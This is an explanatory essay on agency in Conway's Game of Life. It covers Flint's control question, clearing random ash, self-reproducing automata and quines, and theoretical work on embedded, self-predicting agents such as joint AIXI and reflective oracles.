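A glider gun is retargetable in this sense if each goal is for a particular quadrant of the grid to contain a glider, and the contexts are still lifes that are clear of the gun and its four possible firing paths. Turning the gun by 90 degrees switches it from one goal to the next. This change takes only a few words to describe but moves most of the gun's live cells, so whether it is small depends on the measure. A Turing machine built in Life is a clearer case. If the goals are the different outputs it could print, changing the symbols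 on its input tape is a small change by any measure.

Krakovna and Kumar suspect a tradeoff between robustness and retargetability. If a small change can redirect a pattern, a context might make that change. For example, gliders in the context could rewrite the Turing machine's input tape, and the machine would then print the wrong output.

However, the definitions don't force a trade-off, even for the eater. Suppose that gliders approach an eater from far away along one diagonal. If the designer moves the eater three cells along the same diagonal, it will absorb the same gliders and finish alone in its new position. "An eater alone here" and "an eater alone three cells further on" are different goals, and although they are dull, they satisfy the definition. Moving the eater is a small change that switches it from one goal to the other, and it is equally robust for both. No glider in these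 contexts can shift the eater, so none retargets it.

The conflict arises only if *C* includes contexts that make the retargeting change, and its severity depends on how common those contexts are. A designer could put a lock on the Turing machine's tape that opens only to one sequence of 100 gliders and gaps. A random sequence would open it once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, so accidental openings would hardly matter, but a rival who knew the sequence could still change the machine's goal. In Life, a stray glider is much more likely to break the machine than to change its goal, and it would break a machine with a fixed goal just as easily.

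Krakovna and Kumar leave open whether some sets of contexts are so demanding that only an agent-like pattern, such as one that perceives its surroundings, could be robust within them. Flint had already proposed a candidate for such a set.

### The control question

*Agency in Conway's Game of Life* describes a hypothetical square grid with 10³⁰ cells on each side. A designer chooses the starting state of a square in the top-left corner, 10²⁰ cells on each side. All the other cells start live or dead at random, and the designer must choose without seeing them. The control question is whether the designer can make the whole grid resemble a giant smiley face as closely as possible after 10⁶⁰ steps.

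The square covers only one part in 10²⁰ of the grid. Time is less of a constraint, because a glider could cross the grid diagonally in about 4 × 10³⁰ steps. In Krakovna and Kumar's terms, the contexts are all the ways to fill the rest of the grid, the target is the set of grids that look enough like the face, and the question is whether any pattern is robust.

Flint asks for a close match because an exact one may be impossible. Some grids have no predecessor, so they can occur only as starting states. The square also holds only 10⁴⁰ bits, while a full picture holds 10⁶⁰, so for any given starting state of the rest of the grid, the square can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible pictures. The target should therefore have a short description, as a smiley face does.

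One way to succeed would be to build an AI inside the square. It would need sensors, a way to form hypotheses about what lay outside, and the ability to act, move and grow. Flint's AI hypothesis is that any pattern that comes to control a region much larger than itself must do so by "perception, cognition, and action that are recognizably AI-like". Flint expects this to hold in any physics, and compares AI to a nuclear reactor, an assembly of parts that matters because the laws of nature permit a chain reaction.

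An exploding star also affects a region much larger than itself, without any thought. Flint excludes it by requiring that the pattern be able to produce any shape that has a short description. This requires the pattern to be retargetable, and no small change to a star would make its explosion form a face. The AI hypothesis is thus a claim about patterns that are robust in a huge range of surroundings and easy to redirect.

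### A rival in the opposite corner

The control question, as first stated, has a simple negative answer, which Richard Kennaway gave in the comments on Flint's post. The rest of the grid could be empty except for a copy of the designer's square, rotated 180 degrees, in the bottom-right corner. The whole grid would then look the same after a half turn. Life's rule counts neighbours without regard to direction, so the grid would keep this symmetry forever and could never become a smiley face, which lacks it.

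Asking only for a close match doesn't help, because among the cells where a smiley face differs from its upside-down image, a symmetrical grid must get exactly half wrong. The argument applies to every design, however intelligent, but it depends on the target. If the goal were an empty grid, which is symmetrical, the presence of the design's double would not rule out success.

Charlie Steiner objected more generally that the random region might contain an agent just like the designer's, except that its goal is a frowning face, and the two agents can't both succeed. Flint therefore amended the question so that the pattern has to work in at least 99% of random surroundings, although the appendix to the post suggests that 1% would be enough.

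The amendment assumes that rivals are rare. Oscar Cunningham supported this assumption with a short calculation in the same discussion. Suppose that a pattern has *n* cells and that the random area has *A* cells. Ignoring the edges, the pattern could appear in *A* different positions, and at each of them its cells all have the right states with probability 1/2ⁿ. The expected number of copies is therefore

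$$\frac{A}{2^n}, \quad \text{which is at least 1 when } n \leq \log_2 A$$

Cunningham considered an area *A* of 10¹²⁰ cells, for which log₂ *A* is 398.6. An area that size should contain any given pattern of up to about 399 cells, which is roughly a 20-by-20 box. Flint's grid has 10⁶⁰ cells, so the limit there is about 199 cells, or a 14-by-14 box. The chance that Flint's grid contains a given pattern of 1,000 cells is about 1 in 10²⁴¹.

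Cunningham concludes that there is almost certainly no room for anything smart. The estimate covers only patterns in the random filling before the grid evolves, and many different patterns might serve as a rival. But a Life computer needs far more than a few hundred cells, so allowing for alternative designs is unlikely to change the conclusion. Rivals would appear in a large enough grid. Flint notes that if an intelligent pattern fits into a billion cells, a random grid of 2 to the power of a billion cells should contain one. Cunningham would add a wide border of scattered blocks to protect it from gliders.

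### Cutting into the ash

Without rivals, the designer's opponent is ash, which a machine would have to clear away before it could draw anything.

Construction in empty space is already well understood. *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* describes how 15 gliders are enough to make any pattern that can be built from gliders, with the instructions encoded in the distances between them. Hobbyists can also clean up debris if they know exactly what it will be. In one plan from *Miscellaneous topics in Conway's Game of Life* (2022), the builders place custom-made absorbers where earlier stages leave blobs of ash. The absorbers remove the last spaceships, leaving only the finished object. With random ash, a designer doesn't know in advance what to remove.

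The obvious way to clear a path through ash is to fire gliders at it. Cunningham fired them slowly into a field of ash along 20 adjacent paths, hoping that each collision would destroy more ash than it created. This produced a "stalagmite of ash" instead of a tunnel, and another commenter reported the same outcome using glider guns.

Sending gliders along a single path works better. In the forum thread *Life inside the game of life*, the hobbyist itaibn describes tests on long strips of random cells that had already settled into ash. A script sent gliders one after another along the same line at different intervals. The gliders gradually cut a path through the ash at intervals of 200 or 1,000 steps, in some runs for 10,000 cells, but not at intervals of 30 or 100 steps. With one glider every 200 steps, the path grew by about one cell per 20 gliders, or one cell per 4,000 steps. The results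 varied widely between runs, and itaibn warns that the tests were informal and had no statistical analysis.

The path was also only wide enough for gliders, and wider paths were a problem. Switching between two neighbouring lines every 1,000 gliders seemed to work at first, but further tests in January 2015 showed that it didn't. Some objects in the ash can completely absorb a steady stream of gliders, and these turned out to be much more common than itaibn had estimated. Gliders can also set off "crystals", regular growths that creep back towards the gun, though in these tests they usually broke up before reaching it.

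To build anything at the far end, a machine would have to clear a whole area and check that it was clear. One commenter in the thread suggests that the machine could check by setting off a small reaction next to each cell it needs, designed to send back a glider if the space is empty. If the glider returns on time, the machine moves on to the next cell, and if not, it goes back to clearing. The commenter argues that the method doesn't have to be perfect, because the number of machines will still grow if each one tries to make one copy of itself and fails less than half the time. But the commenter doubts that the method would work, because each test might cause an explosion that left more ash than before, and some arrangements of debris would send back a glider even though the space wasn't empty.

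Ash can also hide moving parts. Cunningham points out that a glider gun that survives in the debris is usually firing into an eater, so a machine that removes the eater exposes itself to a stream of gliders. The machine would get no warning, because nothing can spread into empty space faster than a glider, so no signal could arrive ahead of one. Flint replies that nerve signals are also far slower than light, yet animals learn about their surroundings by sampling many photons, none of which they could have intercepted. The comparison seems fair only for a machine so large that a single glider does it little harm.

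About a year after Flint's post, the Life expert Dave Greene reported a "really significant amount of progress" on clearing ash and linked to experiments from October 2021. Greene thought a cleaning mechanism might be surprisingly reliable, though never foolproof, and that it could allow a very slow machine to draw the smiley face more than 99% of the time. A commenter called JBlack strongly expects that no starting pattern in Life could withstand random surroundings, but thinks some less fragile automaton probably allows such a pattern.

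The search was still going on in the summer of 2026. In the forum thread *Construction Challenges and Ideas*, a member describes a reaction in which an ordinary block absorbs a pair of spaceships. Another hobbyist had just found it while looking for groups of spaceships that clear ash. The reaction pleased the forum's oscillator builders, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to clear ash with the same pair, because blocks are among the most common objects in ash. Greene's forecast has not been confirmed, and the control question is still open.

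### Patterns that no machine can build

Nobody knows whether a machine could draw the smiley face, but mathematicians have proved that some other targets are impossible. In *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?* (2022), Salo and Törmä settle two questions John Conway asked about the ancestry of Life patterns.

By 1971 people knew that some grids in the Game of Life have no predecessor. In 1972 Conway offered $50 for a grid that has a predecessor but no "grandfather", meaning no state two steps back that leads to it. The problem stayed open until 2016, when a member of the Life forum found grids whose ancestry stops after one, two and three steps. Salo and Törmä prove that for every number *n* there is a grid with an ancestor *n* steps back but none *n* + 1 steps back.

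Their proof uses a pattern that fills an infinite grid by repeating a block of 18 cells in every direction. Asterisks mark the live cells:

```
* * * . . .
. * . * * *
. . . . * .
```

Every live cell in the repeated pattern has three live neighbours and every dead cell has four, so nothing changes. A computer search showed that the pattern's only predecessor is itself. If someone flips one cell, the disturbance never disappears. It spreads left and right by one column per step, so after *n* steps it is at most 2*n* + 1 columns wide.

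If we trace the disturbed grid backwards, the disturbance must lose at least one column on each side at every step. After *n* steps back it is at most one column wide, and one step earlier there is no room for it. An ancestor *n* + 1 steps back would therefore have to be the undisturbed pattern. But that pattern stays undisturbed forever, so the grid has no such ancestor. Salo and Törmä show that a finite piece of the grid is enough for this argument.

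Conway also asked whether a stable pattern could be its own only possible predecessor. Salo and Törmä found a still life that contains such a part. If the part is on the grid now, it must have been in the same place at every earlier step, so no glider collision or machine can make it. According to Esolang, a wiki about unusual programming languages, it measures 22 by 28 cells, and in the same year Cunningham found an oscillator, 60 by 53 cells, that is also impossible to build. It is still unknown whether a still life can force *all* of its live cells to have been there before.

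These theorems set limits that no machine in the designer's square could overcome, however intelligent. A state of the grid can appear after 10⁶⁰ steps only if it has an ancestry at least that long. No machine could achieve the goal of putting the unbuildable still life in the bottom-right corner unless the random filling had already put the forced part there. That is unlikely, because a 22-by-28 box has 616 cells, three times as many as a specific pattern can have and still be likely to appear by chance anywhere in Flint's grid.

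Neither limit rules out the smiley face. A designer could draw it with well-separated blocks, which gliders can build and which last forever. So the theorems restrict which goals a pattern can have, but they leave Flint's question open. Salo and Törmä show that questions of this general kind are hard to answer by computation. Given two finite patterns, it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether any grid that contains the first will ever turn into one that contains the second. It is therefore at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

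### Learning to steer an automaton

Hobbyists try to design a controller, but a controller can also be trained. *Control of Cellular Automata by Moving Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Bagnoli, Sellami and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on a much easier goal than a smiley face. Its agents move around a grid of live and dead cells and try to bring the proportion of live cells to a chosen level.

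Each agent sees a square of nine cells, counts how many are live, and can change only the cell in the middle. Its strategy is a list of ten probabilities of making the middle cell live, one for each count from 0 to 9. To learn, it flips the middle cell, lets the automaton take one step and counts again. The agent becomes more likely to make the same change at the same starting count if the new count is closer to the target, and less likely if it is further away.

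The agents did well when the automaton was passive, meaning that cells changed only when an agent changed them. They learned to add live cells where the count was too low and remove them where it was too high, and this brought the whole grid close to the target.

Bagnoli and colleagues then changed the rule slightly so that any cell with no live neighbours flips at each step. Without agents, this automaton never settles with fewer than about 38% of its cells live. The agents could still reach a target of 60%. When the target was an empty grid, they learned the right response to every count they could influence, but 20 agents on a 100 by 100 grid reduced the proportion of live cells only to about 30%.

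In Life the agents failed almost completely. Without interference, the grid settles with up to about 3% of its cells live, and the target was in this range. A single agent always drove the grid to extinction. Several agents could keep it alive while learning, but applying the strategy they learned also led to extinction. Bagnoli and colleagues also set an impossible target of nine live cells out of nine, which taught the agents to make every cell live, but even then 20 agents raised the proportion only to 6%.

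The failure is due partly to Life's rules and partly to the agents' design. A live cell with no live neighbours dies at the next step, so an agent that adds one to an empty patch sees no improvement and learns nothing from it. A lone agent changes only one cell per step, so no strategy lets it restart an empty grid. Three agents could restart it by placing three cells in a row at the same moment, but these agents have no memory, can't coordinate, and judge each action by its result one step later. The experiment shows that a short-sighted learner that succeeds in a passive world can be nearly helpless in an active one, but it is weak evidence about what a better learner could do.

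The agents also had an unfair advantage in that their strategies exist outside the grid, so nothing on it can damage them. A pattern built to answer Flint's control question would also have to protect its own memory from the ash.

### How much intelligence the pattern needs

The hobbyist who cut paths through ash, writing as itaibn0, raised a serious objection to the AI hypothesis in the discussion of *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*. It depends on a distinction between "outer" intelligence, which the designer needs to create a pattern, and "inner" intelligence, which the pattern shows in how it responds to new situations. For example, a rocket that hits its target takes great ingenuity to design but doesn't need much intelligence in flight.

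According to itaibn0, a pattern that solved the control question could be like the rocket. Ash is much the same everywhere, a random scatter of a few kinds of small object, so a method that clears one part of the grid will clear the rest. Finding the method might be extremely hard, but whoever found it could build it into the starting pattern as a fixed routine. The pattern would have to track its position and its cleaning progress, but would not need to form hypotheses.

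Flint replied that matter in our universe is also spread fairly evenly, yet rearranging the cosmos from a small starting device seems to require something like an AI. If a simple machine could do the equivalent in Life, Flint would want to know what makes the two worlds different. If simple machines could do it in our universe too, Flint would rather study them than AI, because intelligence is interesting for its power to shape the future.

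itaibn0 replied that our universe is uniform only at the largest scales. At smaller scales it contains stars, planets and raindrops, and intelligence is valuable because it can deal with such variety. Ash has little structure between the size of a blinker and the size of the whole grid. If that is right, a pattern in Life has less variety for intelligence to deal with.

The work on ash tends to support itaibn0. A gun that fires every 200 steps can cut a path without any perception. The proposed test for empty space is a kind of perception, but it yields only one bit at a time, and the response to each result is fixed in advance. Wolfram's *What Can We Learn about Engineering & Innovation from Half a Century of the Game of Life* describes the engineering of Life patterns as a mixture of human effort and automated search, so most of the intelligence involved is outside the grid. But nobody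 has yet cleared a large area of random ash by any method, so a working machine could still need more internal intelligence than itaibn0 expects.

Vanessa Kosoy proposed a change that would make the question a better test of intelligence. In Flint's version, the designer knows the rule and that the surroundings are random. Kosoy suggests filling the rest of the grid by a process that makes patterns with short descriptions more likely, much as AIXI gives more weight to short programs. The surroundings would then contain regularities that the designer couldn't predict, and a successful pattern might have to discover them.

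The hypothesis also risks becoming true by definition. Richard Ngo objected that trees and bacteria started small and have reshaped the Earth without being intelligent. Flint accepted the examples but saw no difference in kind between them and future AI systems. Ngo thought this implied a very unusual definition of "AI". Flint answered that anyone who built a robot that could gather resources and reproduce as well as a bacterium could fairly call it an AI. If "AI" includes such a robot, the hypothesis is much easier to believe, but it no longer implies that a successful pattern must think.

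Flint's comparison with bacteria is apt in one respect, since the pattern could hardly do without the ability to build machines that build other machines. Gliders travel along diagonals and the other common spaceships along rows or columns, so guns that stayed inside the designer's square could aim directly at less than a billionth of the grid. To reach the rest, the pattern would have to start a chain of construction outside the square, working entirely from instructions it carried at the start.

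## Self-description, self-models and self-prediction

Instructions for a chain of construction have to cover machines that build more machines, so the pattern must carry a plan of itself. That sounds like self-knowledge, but it is easy to run together three different abilities:

- **Self-description** is holding a stored encoding of oneself that one can copy or build from. A bacterium's genome works roughly like this, though the bacterium never consults it to make a decision.
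- **Choosing with a self-model** is using a representation of oneself to work out what different actions would lead to. A robot does this when it calculates whether its arm would fit through a gap, even if it has no record of its own program.
- **Self-prediction** is forecasting one's own next action. A person can predict that she will order her usual coffee without knowing anything about her neurons.

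### Von Neumann's constructor

A machine that builds a copy of itself seems to need a complete plan of itself. If the plan is part of the machine, it must include a plan of the plan, and so on without end. The plan is also too big to fit inside the machine. In John von Neumann's scheme, it lists the state of every cell in a rectangle, with a separator after each entry, so a machine of *a* by *b* cells needs a plan of at least 2*ab* + 12 cells, more than twice the machine's own size.

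Von Neumann explained how to avoid both problems in a 1948 lecture, *The general and logical theory of automata*. The design has four parts:

1. The constructor, *A*, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine.
2. The copier, *B*, reads a description and makes a second copy of it, without interpreting it.
3. The controller, *C*, makes *A* build the new machine, then makes *B* copy the description and insert the copy into the new machine, and finally releases the result.
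4. The tape holds the description.

Let *D* stand for *A*, *B* and *C* together, and let *I*(*X*) be the description of a machine *X*. If *D* has the tape *I*(*X*), it builds *X* and gives it a tape of its own:

$$D + I(X) \;\text{ produces }\; X + I(X)$$

This works for every machine *X*, and *D* is a machine, so *X* can be *D*:

$$D + I(D) \;\text{ produces }\; D + I(D)$$

The tape describes only *D* and needs no description of itself, because the copier can duplicate a tape of any length without one. A machine with a constructor but no copier would produce offspring that had no tapes and so could build nothing, while a machine with only a copier would produce only tapes.

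Von Neumann concluded that "no vicious circle is involved", because an engineer can finish *D*, then write *I*(*D*) and attach it without changing *D*. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the early history of self-reproducing machines, also credits the double use of the tape with avoiding an infinite regress.

The tape can also describe an extra device *F*, which the machine will then build each time it reproduces. A random change to the description of *F* passes to all later generations without stopping reproduction, while a change to the description of *D* usually stops it. For Flint's control question, *F* might be a device that clears ash.

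Von Neumann used a tape, although the machine could in principle inspect itself, because inspection could change the machine it was meant to record. To read a cell, the machine has to stimulate it and observe the reaction. The tape's cells are inert, but the machine's working parts might respond by changing their neighbours. He also suspected that copying a machine without a description would lead to a logical paradox. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) mentions later patterns that replicate by inspecting themselves, so this can't be true of every design.

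Nobody ran von Neumann's full machine in his lifetime. It would have needed an estimated 50,000 to 200,000 cells. *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* describes the first working version, which Pesavento built with Renato Nobili in 1994. They slightly extended von Neumann's 29-state rule so that signals could cross and single cells could store a bit. The machine scans its tape to find where the new tape should go, measure the tape's length, copy it, and finally build the new machine and start it. It copies the tape before building the machine, the reverse of the order in the lecture, but the logic is the same.

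Reading a bit in this machine always sets it to 1, so the reading head has to restore each 0 before moving on. Pesavento concedes that such machines cannot tolerate faults and are therefore poor models of living things. A self-description specifies how to build a copy, but it does not help the machine detect or repair damage.

### The same trick in two lines of code

A program that prints its own text, known as a quine, works in the same way. Here is one in the programming language Python:

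```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores text, *s*, which serves as the tape. The second line uses *s* twice, as a template for the whole program and as the text inserted, in quotation marks, at the point marked `%r`. (`\n` starts a new line, and `%%` produces a single percent sign.) The template contains everything in the program except its own text, which the program adds by copying.

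Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem shows that this trick is fully general. Let *Q* be any computable procedure that takes the text of a program and some input *y*. Then there is a program *p* such that

$$p(y) = Q(p, y) \quad \text{for every input } y$$

So a programmer can write code as if it had access to its own complete text. The quine is the case in which *Q* returns that text. If both occurrences of `print(...)` above become `print(len(...))`, the program prints 50, the number of characters in the new version.

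An agent can therefore hold a complete description of its own program, but this does not guarantee that it can predict its own output. Suppose a predictor takes any program and forecasts whether it will output 0 or 1. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program that obtains its own text, runs the predictor on it, and outputs the opposite of the forecast. The predictor must either be wrong about this program or never answer.

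### Loops that copy themselves

Von Neumann's machine is a universal constructor, meaning that it can build any machine its tape describes. Later researchers often treated this ability as a requirement for true self-reproduction. Langton (1984), in *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata*, objected that the requirement would exclude every living thing, since no organism is known to be a universal constructor.

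Dropping the requirement would let trivial cases count as self-reproduction. For example, one rule makes a cell live whenever it and its four nearest neighbours include an odd number of live cells. Under this rule, a single live cell becomes five separate live cells after two steps, but the rule does all the copying. Langton proposed instead that a pattern must direct its own reproduction and use its stored information twice, as instructions to carry out and as data to copy. Biologists call the corresponding processes in living cells translation and transcription.

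Langton's loop meets this standard with 86 cells and eight states per cell. It is a square ring of channel, enclosed by a sheath, with an arm extending from one corner. Its description is a stream of signals that circulates inside the ring:

```
70 70 70 70 70 70 40 40
```

Each "70" signal lengthens the arm by one cell, and the two "40" signals together make it turn left. Every signal splits in two where the arm joins the ring. One copy continues round the ring, and the other travels down the arm and takes effect at the tip. One circuit of the signals builds one side and one corner of the new loop, so four circuits build the whole square. The arm then closes on itself, trapping signals inside the new ring, and the two loops separate. After 151 steps, both loops are ready to reproduce.

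The hard part was fitting the description inside the loop. Langton started from components that Edgar Codd had designed for a simpler version of von Neumann's machine, in which extending an arm by one cell took six cells of signal. Making the loop square cut the instructions to a quarter of their length, but they were still too long. Langton then changed the automaton's rule so that each signal did more. This moved some of the information needed to build a loop from the loop into the rule, which serves as the physics of the loop's world.

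Langton accepts this, and requires only that the parent be mainly responsible for the copy. That makes self-reproduction a matter of degree, like the agency of the Lenia creatures, whose abilities also depend on a specially tuned rule. John Byl later reduced the loop to a 12-cell version that replicates in 25 steps.

The loop also shows that a system can contain a description of itself without using it to compare possible actions. Its response to crowding is fixed. If a neighbour occupies the space where its next offspring should go, the loop withdraws its arm and blocks its own channel. Its signals run into the blockage and disappear, leaving an empty ring. A growing colony thus has a living edge around a dead core, much like a coral reef.

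### Computing is not enough for replicating

A world that can run any program might seem certain to support self-replicators, since any programming language that can express every computation has quines. Cotler and colleagues proved in October 2025 that this is false. They distinguish two senses in which an automaton can be universal:

- It is **locally universal** if it can run any computer program within a finite region, which may grow as the program needs more memory. The translation between the program and the cells must be simple enough that the automaton does the real computing.
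- It is **globally universal** if it can imitate every other automaton with the same number of dimensions or fewer, cell by cell across the whole grid, with each small block of cells standing for one cell of the automaton it imitates.

Life is universal in both senses. A globally universal automaton can imitate von Neumann's, so it must support universal self-replicators, meaning patterns that can both reproduce and run any program. Automata that support such replicators are always locally universal, but neither statement works in reverse:

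$$\text{globally universal} \;\subsetneq\; \text{has universal self-replicators} \;\subsetneq\; \text{locally universal}$$

The first gap comes from reversible automata, in which every state of the grid has exactly one predecessor. Some of them contain universal self-replicators, but none can simulate a rule that erases everything, because a reversible rule preserves all information.

For the second gap, Cotler and colleagues built an automaton of "non-talking heads". Its cells form a line that serves as a tape, and moving heads that can each run any computation read and write on it. Two heads stop if they come close to each other. Each head also marks every cell it leaves with an arrow showing which way it went, and a head stops when it meets a cell another head has marked. A head can therefore copy text within its own territory forever, but it cannot make another head or pass instructions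 to one.

To prove that nothing in this automaton replicates, Cotler and colleagues used a deliberately weak test. It requires that some bounded pattern go through at least two different stages, and that the number of copies going through the same stages grow without limit. Even a loop passes this test, but the non-talking heads fail it. Using a weak test makes the proof stronger, because anything that deserves to be called a self-replicator would have to pass. Passing would not show much, however, and they say that a full definition of non-trivial replication is still missing.

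They also showed that replication is possible in one dimension. They redesigned von Neumann's machine to build its offspring directly beside it, so that the whole process stays within a strip at most 2,000 cells high. They then treated each column of the strip as one cell of a one-dimensional automaton. The result is theoretical rather than practical, because the new automaton has 29²⁰⁰⁰ states per cell, a number with 2,925 digits. Cotler and colleagues conjecture that Rule 110, a one-dimensional automaton with only two states per cell, contains universal self-replicators, but whether it does is unknown.

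A quine copies a description but not the computer that runs it. The same is largely true in worlds where an outside processor runs programs in a shared memory. Replicators that arise spontaneously in program soups mostly copy text. In von Neumann's and Langton's worlds, the pattern must also build its offspring's machinery. A testbed may therefore be able to run any agent's decision procedure without the agent being able to build a helper or a successor.

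### How much of the world fits in a memory

Von Neumann's tape describes the design of a machine in a standard starting state. An agent that wants to know the present state of its whole world, including itself, faces a stricter limit. Suppose the world has *N* two-state cells and the agent's memory consists of *n* of them, with *n* smaller than *N*. The world has 2ᴺ possible states and the memory has 2ⁿ. Under any fixed code, each memory state can stand for only one state of the world, so the share of world states that the memory can record exactly is at most

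$$\frac{2^n}{2^N} = \frac{1}{2^{N-n}}$$

No proper part of a world can store an arbitrary current state of the whole. For example, in a world of four binary cells, two of which serve as memory, at most four of the 16 states can have an exact record. A different encoding can change which states have one, but it can't raise that limit.

The limit matters much less if the world is highly compressible. Take a Life grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells, which has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, cells in total. Suppose it is empty apart from one machine and 30 gliders, and that the machine has 10,000 bits of memory. The machine could store the following:

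| What the record covers | Bits |
|---|---|
| 30 gliders, each with 20 bits for position and 4 for its state | 720 |
| The machine's design (an assumed figure) | 8,000 |
| The machine's position | 20 |
| Total | 8,740 |

The record must also cover the memory, because the memory is part of the grid. Listing the memory's contents bit by bit would start the regress again, but the record can include a short note, "the memory holds this record, followed by blanks", just as the quine inserts its own text. There are 1,260 bits left for the note. The machine then has an exact description of a world with about 100 times as many bits as its memory. The counting limit still holds, because almost every other state of the grid would be impossible to record.

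Gliders soon collide, and their debris could take far more than 720 bits to list. A short description still always exists, because Life is deterministic and the present state is fixed by the starting state and the number of steps since then. A count of up to a million steps takes only 20 bits. But to work out a particular cell's current state from this description, the machine might have to simulate a million steps of a million cells. The machine is itself a slow pattern on the same grid, so the real grid would be far ahead by the time it finished.

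A useful model therefore has to be fast to run as well as short. Simple arithmetic gives a lone glider's position at any later time, but there is usually no such shortcut for a field of colliding debris. An embedded agent can have an exact description of its world, including itself, and still be unable to predict either in time to act.

### Agents that the world computes

Von Neumann's machine and Langton's loops have run on cellular automaton grids, but the theories of self-predicting agents still consist of definitions, theorems and small examples worked out on paper.

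Orseau and Ring put the agent into the world in two stages. In the first, which they call space embedding, the environment stores the agent's code and memory and can overwrite them, but an outside computer with unlimited power still runs the code. The agent proposes its next version, and the environment returns the version that will run. No such agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, because for each agent there is an environment that gives it no reward and rewards all the others.

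The second stage, space-time embedding, removes that computer, and the environment itself computes the agent. Orseau and Ring define the best agent as

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\ell}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t}) \left[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\right]$$

Here π₁ is the agent's starting state, at most ℓ bits long, and πₜ is whatever the agent's part of the world contains at step *t*. The function ρ gives the probability of each next state, *u* scores the history so far, and γₜ is the weight given to step *t*. AIXI's formula has a maximum at every step because AIXI chooses at every step, whereas this formula has only one, over the starting state, because whoever writes the initial program makes the only choice.

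Orseau and Ring illustrate this with Life. A designer fills a square of cells, part of which forms a "heart", and scores 1 for every step the heart survives. Gliders from outside can destroy it, so the best starting square is the one whose heart survives longest on average. This resembles Flint's control question, except that the goal is survival rather than a picture. They suggest that a large enough square might have to learn about its surroundings to protect its heart, but they did not build one.

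The formula does not require the agent to have a self-model, or even to represent its own score. A good design would include a self-model only if it helped. The formula can be used to score any pattern, but it gives almost no guidance on designing one.

An agent that reasons about its later states can put off a task forever. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies agents that use formal logic to reason about their future versions as ordinary parts of the environment. Suppose such an agent must press a button once, on any day it likes. Today it reasons that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't need to press it now. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. Blocking the faulty reasoning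 in the obvious way leaves the agent unable to justify even harmless changes to itself.

### Predicting one's own actions

Wyeth and Hutter call their self-predicting version of AIXI "joint AIXI". It treats its actions and percepts (observations and rewards) as the output of a single program, so its own actions become evidence about the world.

For example, suppose only two hypotheses remain and they are equally likely. In one, the agent goes left 90% of the time and there is food on the left. In the other, the agent goes left 10% of the time and there is no food there. Ordinary AIXI treats its action as a free input, so it gives a 50% chance of food on the left whichever way it goes. Joint AIXI counts going left as evidence for the hypothesis in which it usually does so, which raises the chance of food there to 90%.

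The proof that joint AIXI can fail in a world that echoes its actions uses an endless sequence of actions for which its predictor never settles on a high probability that the percept will match the action. The probability it gives to the whole run of correct percepts falls towards zero. With ordinary AIXI's predictor, that probability never falls below some fixed positive value, because one of its hypotheses is that the world echoes. Joint AIXI's hypotheses, unlike ordinary AIXI's, must also explain the actions, and no program can generate the sequence in the proof.

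The positive result depends on a technical repair. Some of the programs in the predictor's mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities it gives to all possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter rescale them at every step:

$$\hat{\xi}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_{x'} \xi(x' \mid x_{<t})}$$

With this change, the predictor learns every deterministic environment whose percepts a program could compute from the history. Its probability for the correct next percept tends to 1, even if an adversary picks the actions. A Life grid that starts with finitely many live cells would qualify once someone specified which cells carry the agent's actions and percepts. The theorem does not guarantee that the predictor learns quickly or that the agent acts well. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to environments with randomness.

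They had to allow for an adversary because AIXI has no hypothesis that fits its own behaviour. Its actions are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses. Reflective oracles remove this mismatch. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than *p*?", even when the program can consult the oracle too. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

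That freedom lets the oracle handle a program that does the opposite of whatever is predicted. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Neither definite answer can be right. But if the oracle answers yes with probability one half, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to give either answer. It predicts the program's probabilities correctly without having to predict each output.

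Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used this idea to build a version of AIXI that is no harder to compute than the environments it considers. Its hypotheses can therefore include worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because a computer can approximate one such oracle increasingly well over time. The agent still assumes unlimited computing power, however, so it is unclear how it would evaluate a chance to improve itself. The sparse Life grid poses a small version of the same difficulty, because the time needed to compute a prediction limits the machine there.

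### Treating similar agents as evidence

Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to study groups of agents that predict themselves and each other. Their main example is the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two copies of an agent each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Typically, each copy gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

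Suppose an agent believes that the other will make the same choice with probability *q*, whichever choice that is. Its expected payoffs are

$$\text{cooperate: } 3q \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } q + 5(1-q) = 5 - 4q$$

Under evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would indicate about the rest of the world, cooperating is better whenever *q* is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. Causal decision theory counts only what the action would cause. It holds the other agent's choice fixed, so defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other agent does.

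A cellular automaton makes the case for the evidential calculation unusually clear. If two copies of a Life computer face each other on a grid that looks the same after a half turn, the rule preserves that symmetry forever, so one copy cannot cooperate while the other defects. A causal theorist can accept this and still object that neither copy's choice *causes* the other's. But neither copy can ever receive the payoff of 5 that makes defection attractive.

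A single stray glider on one side breaks the symmetry, however, and *q* then depends on how similar the two machines remain. Meulemans and colleagues intend their theory for such imperfect cases. Their agents estimate the similarity from experience and do not need to read each other's code.

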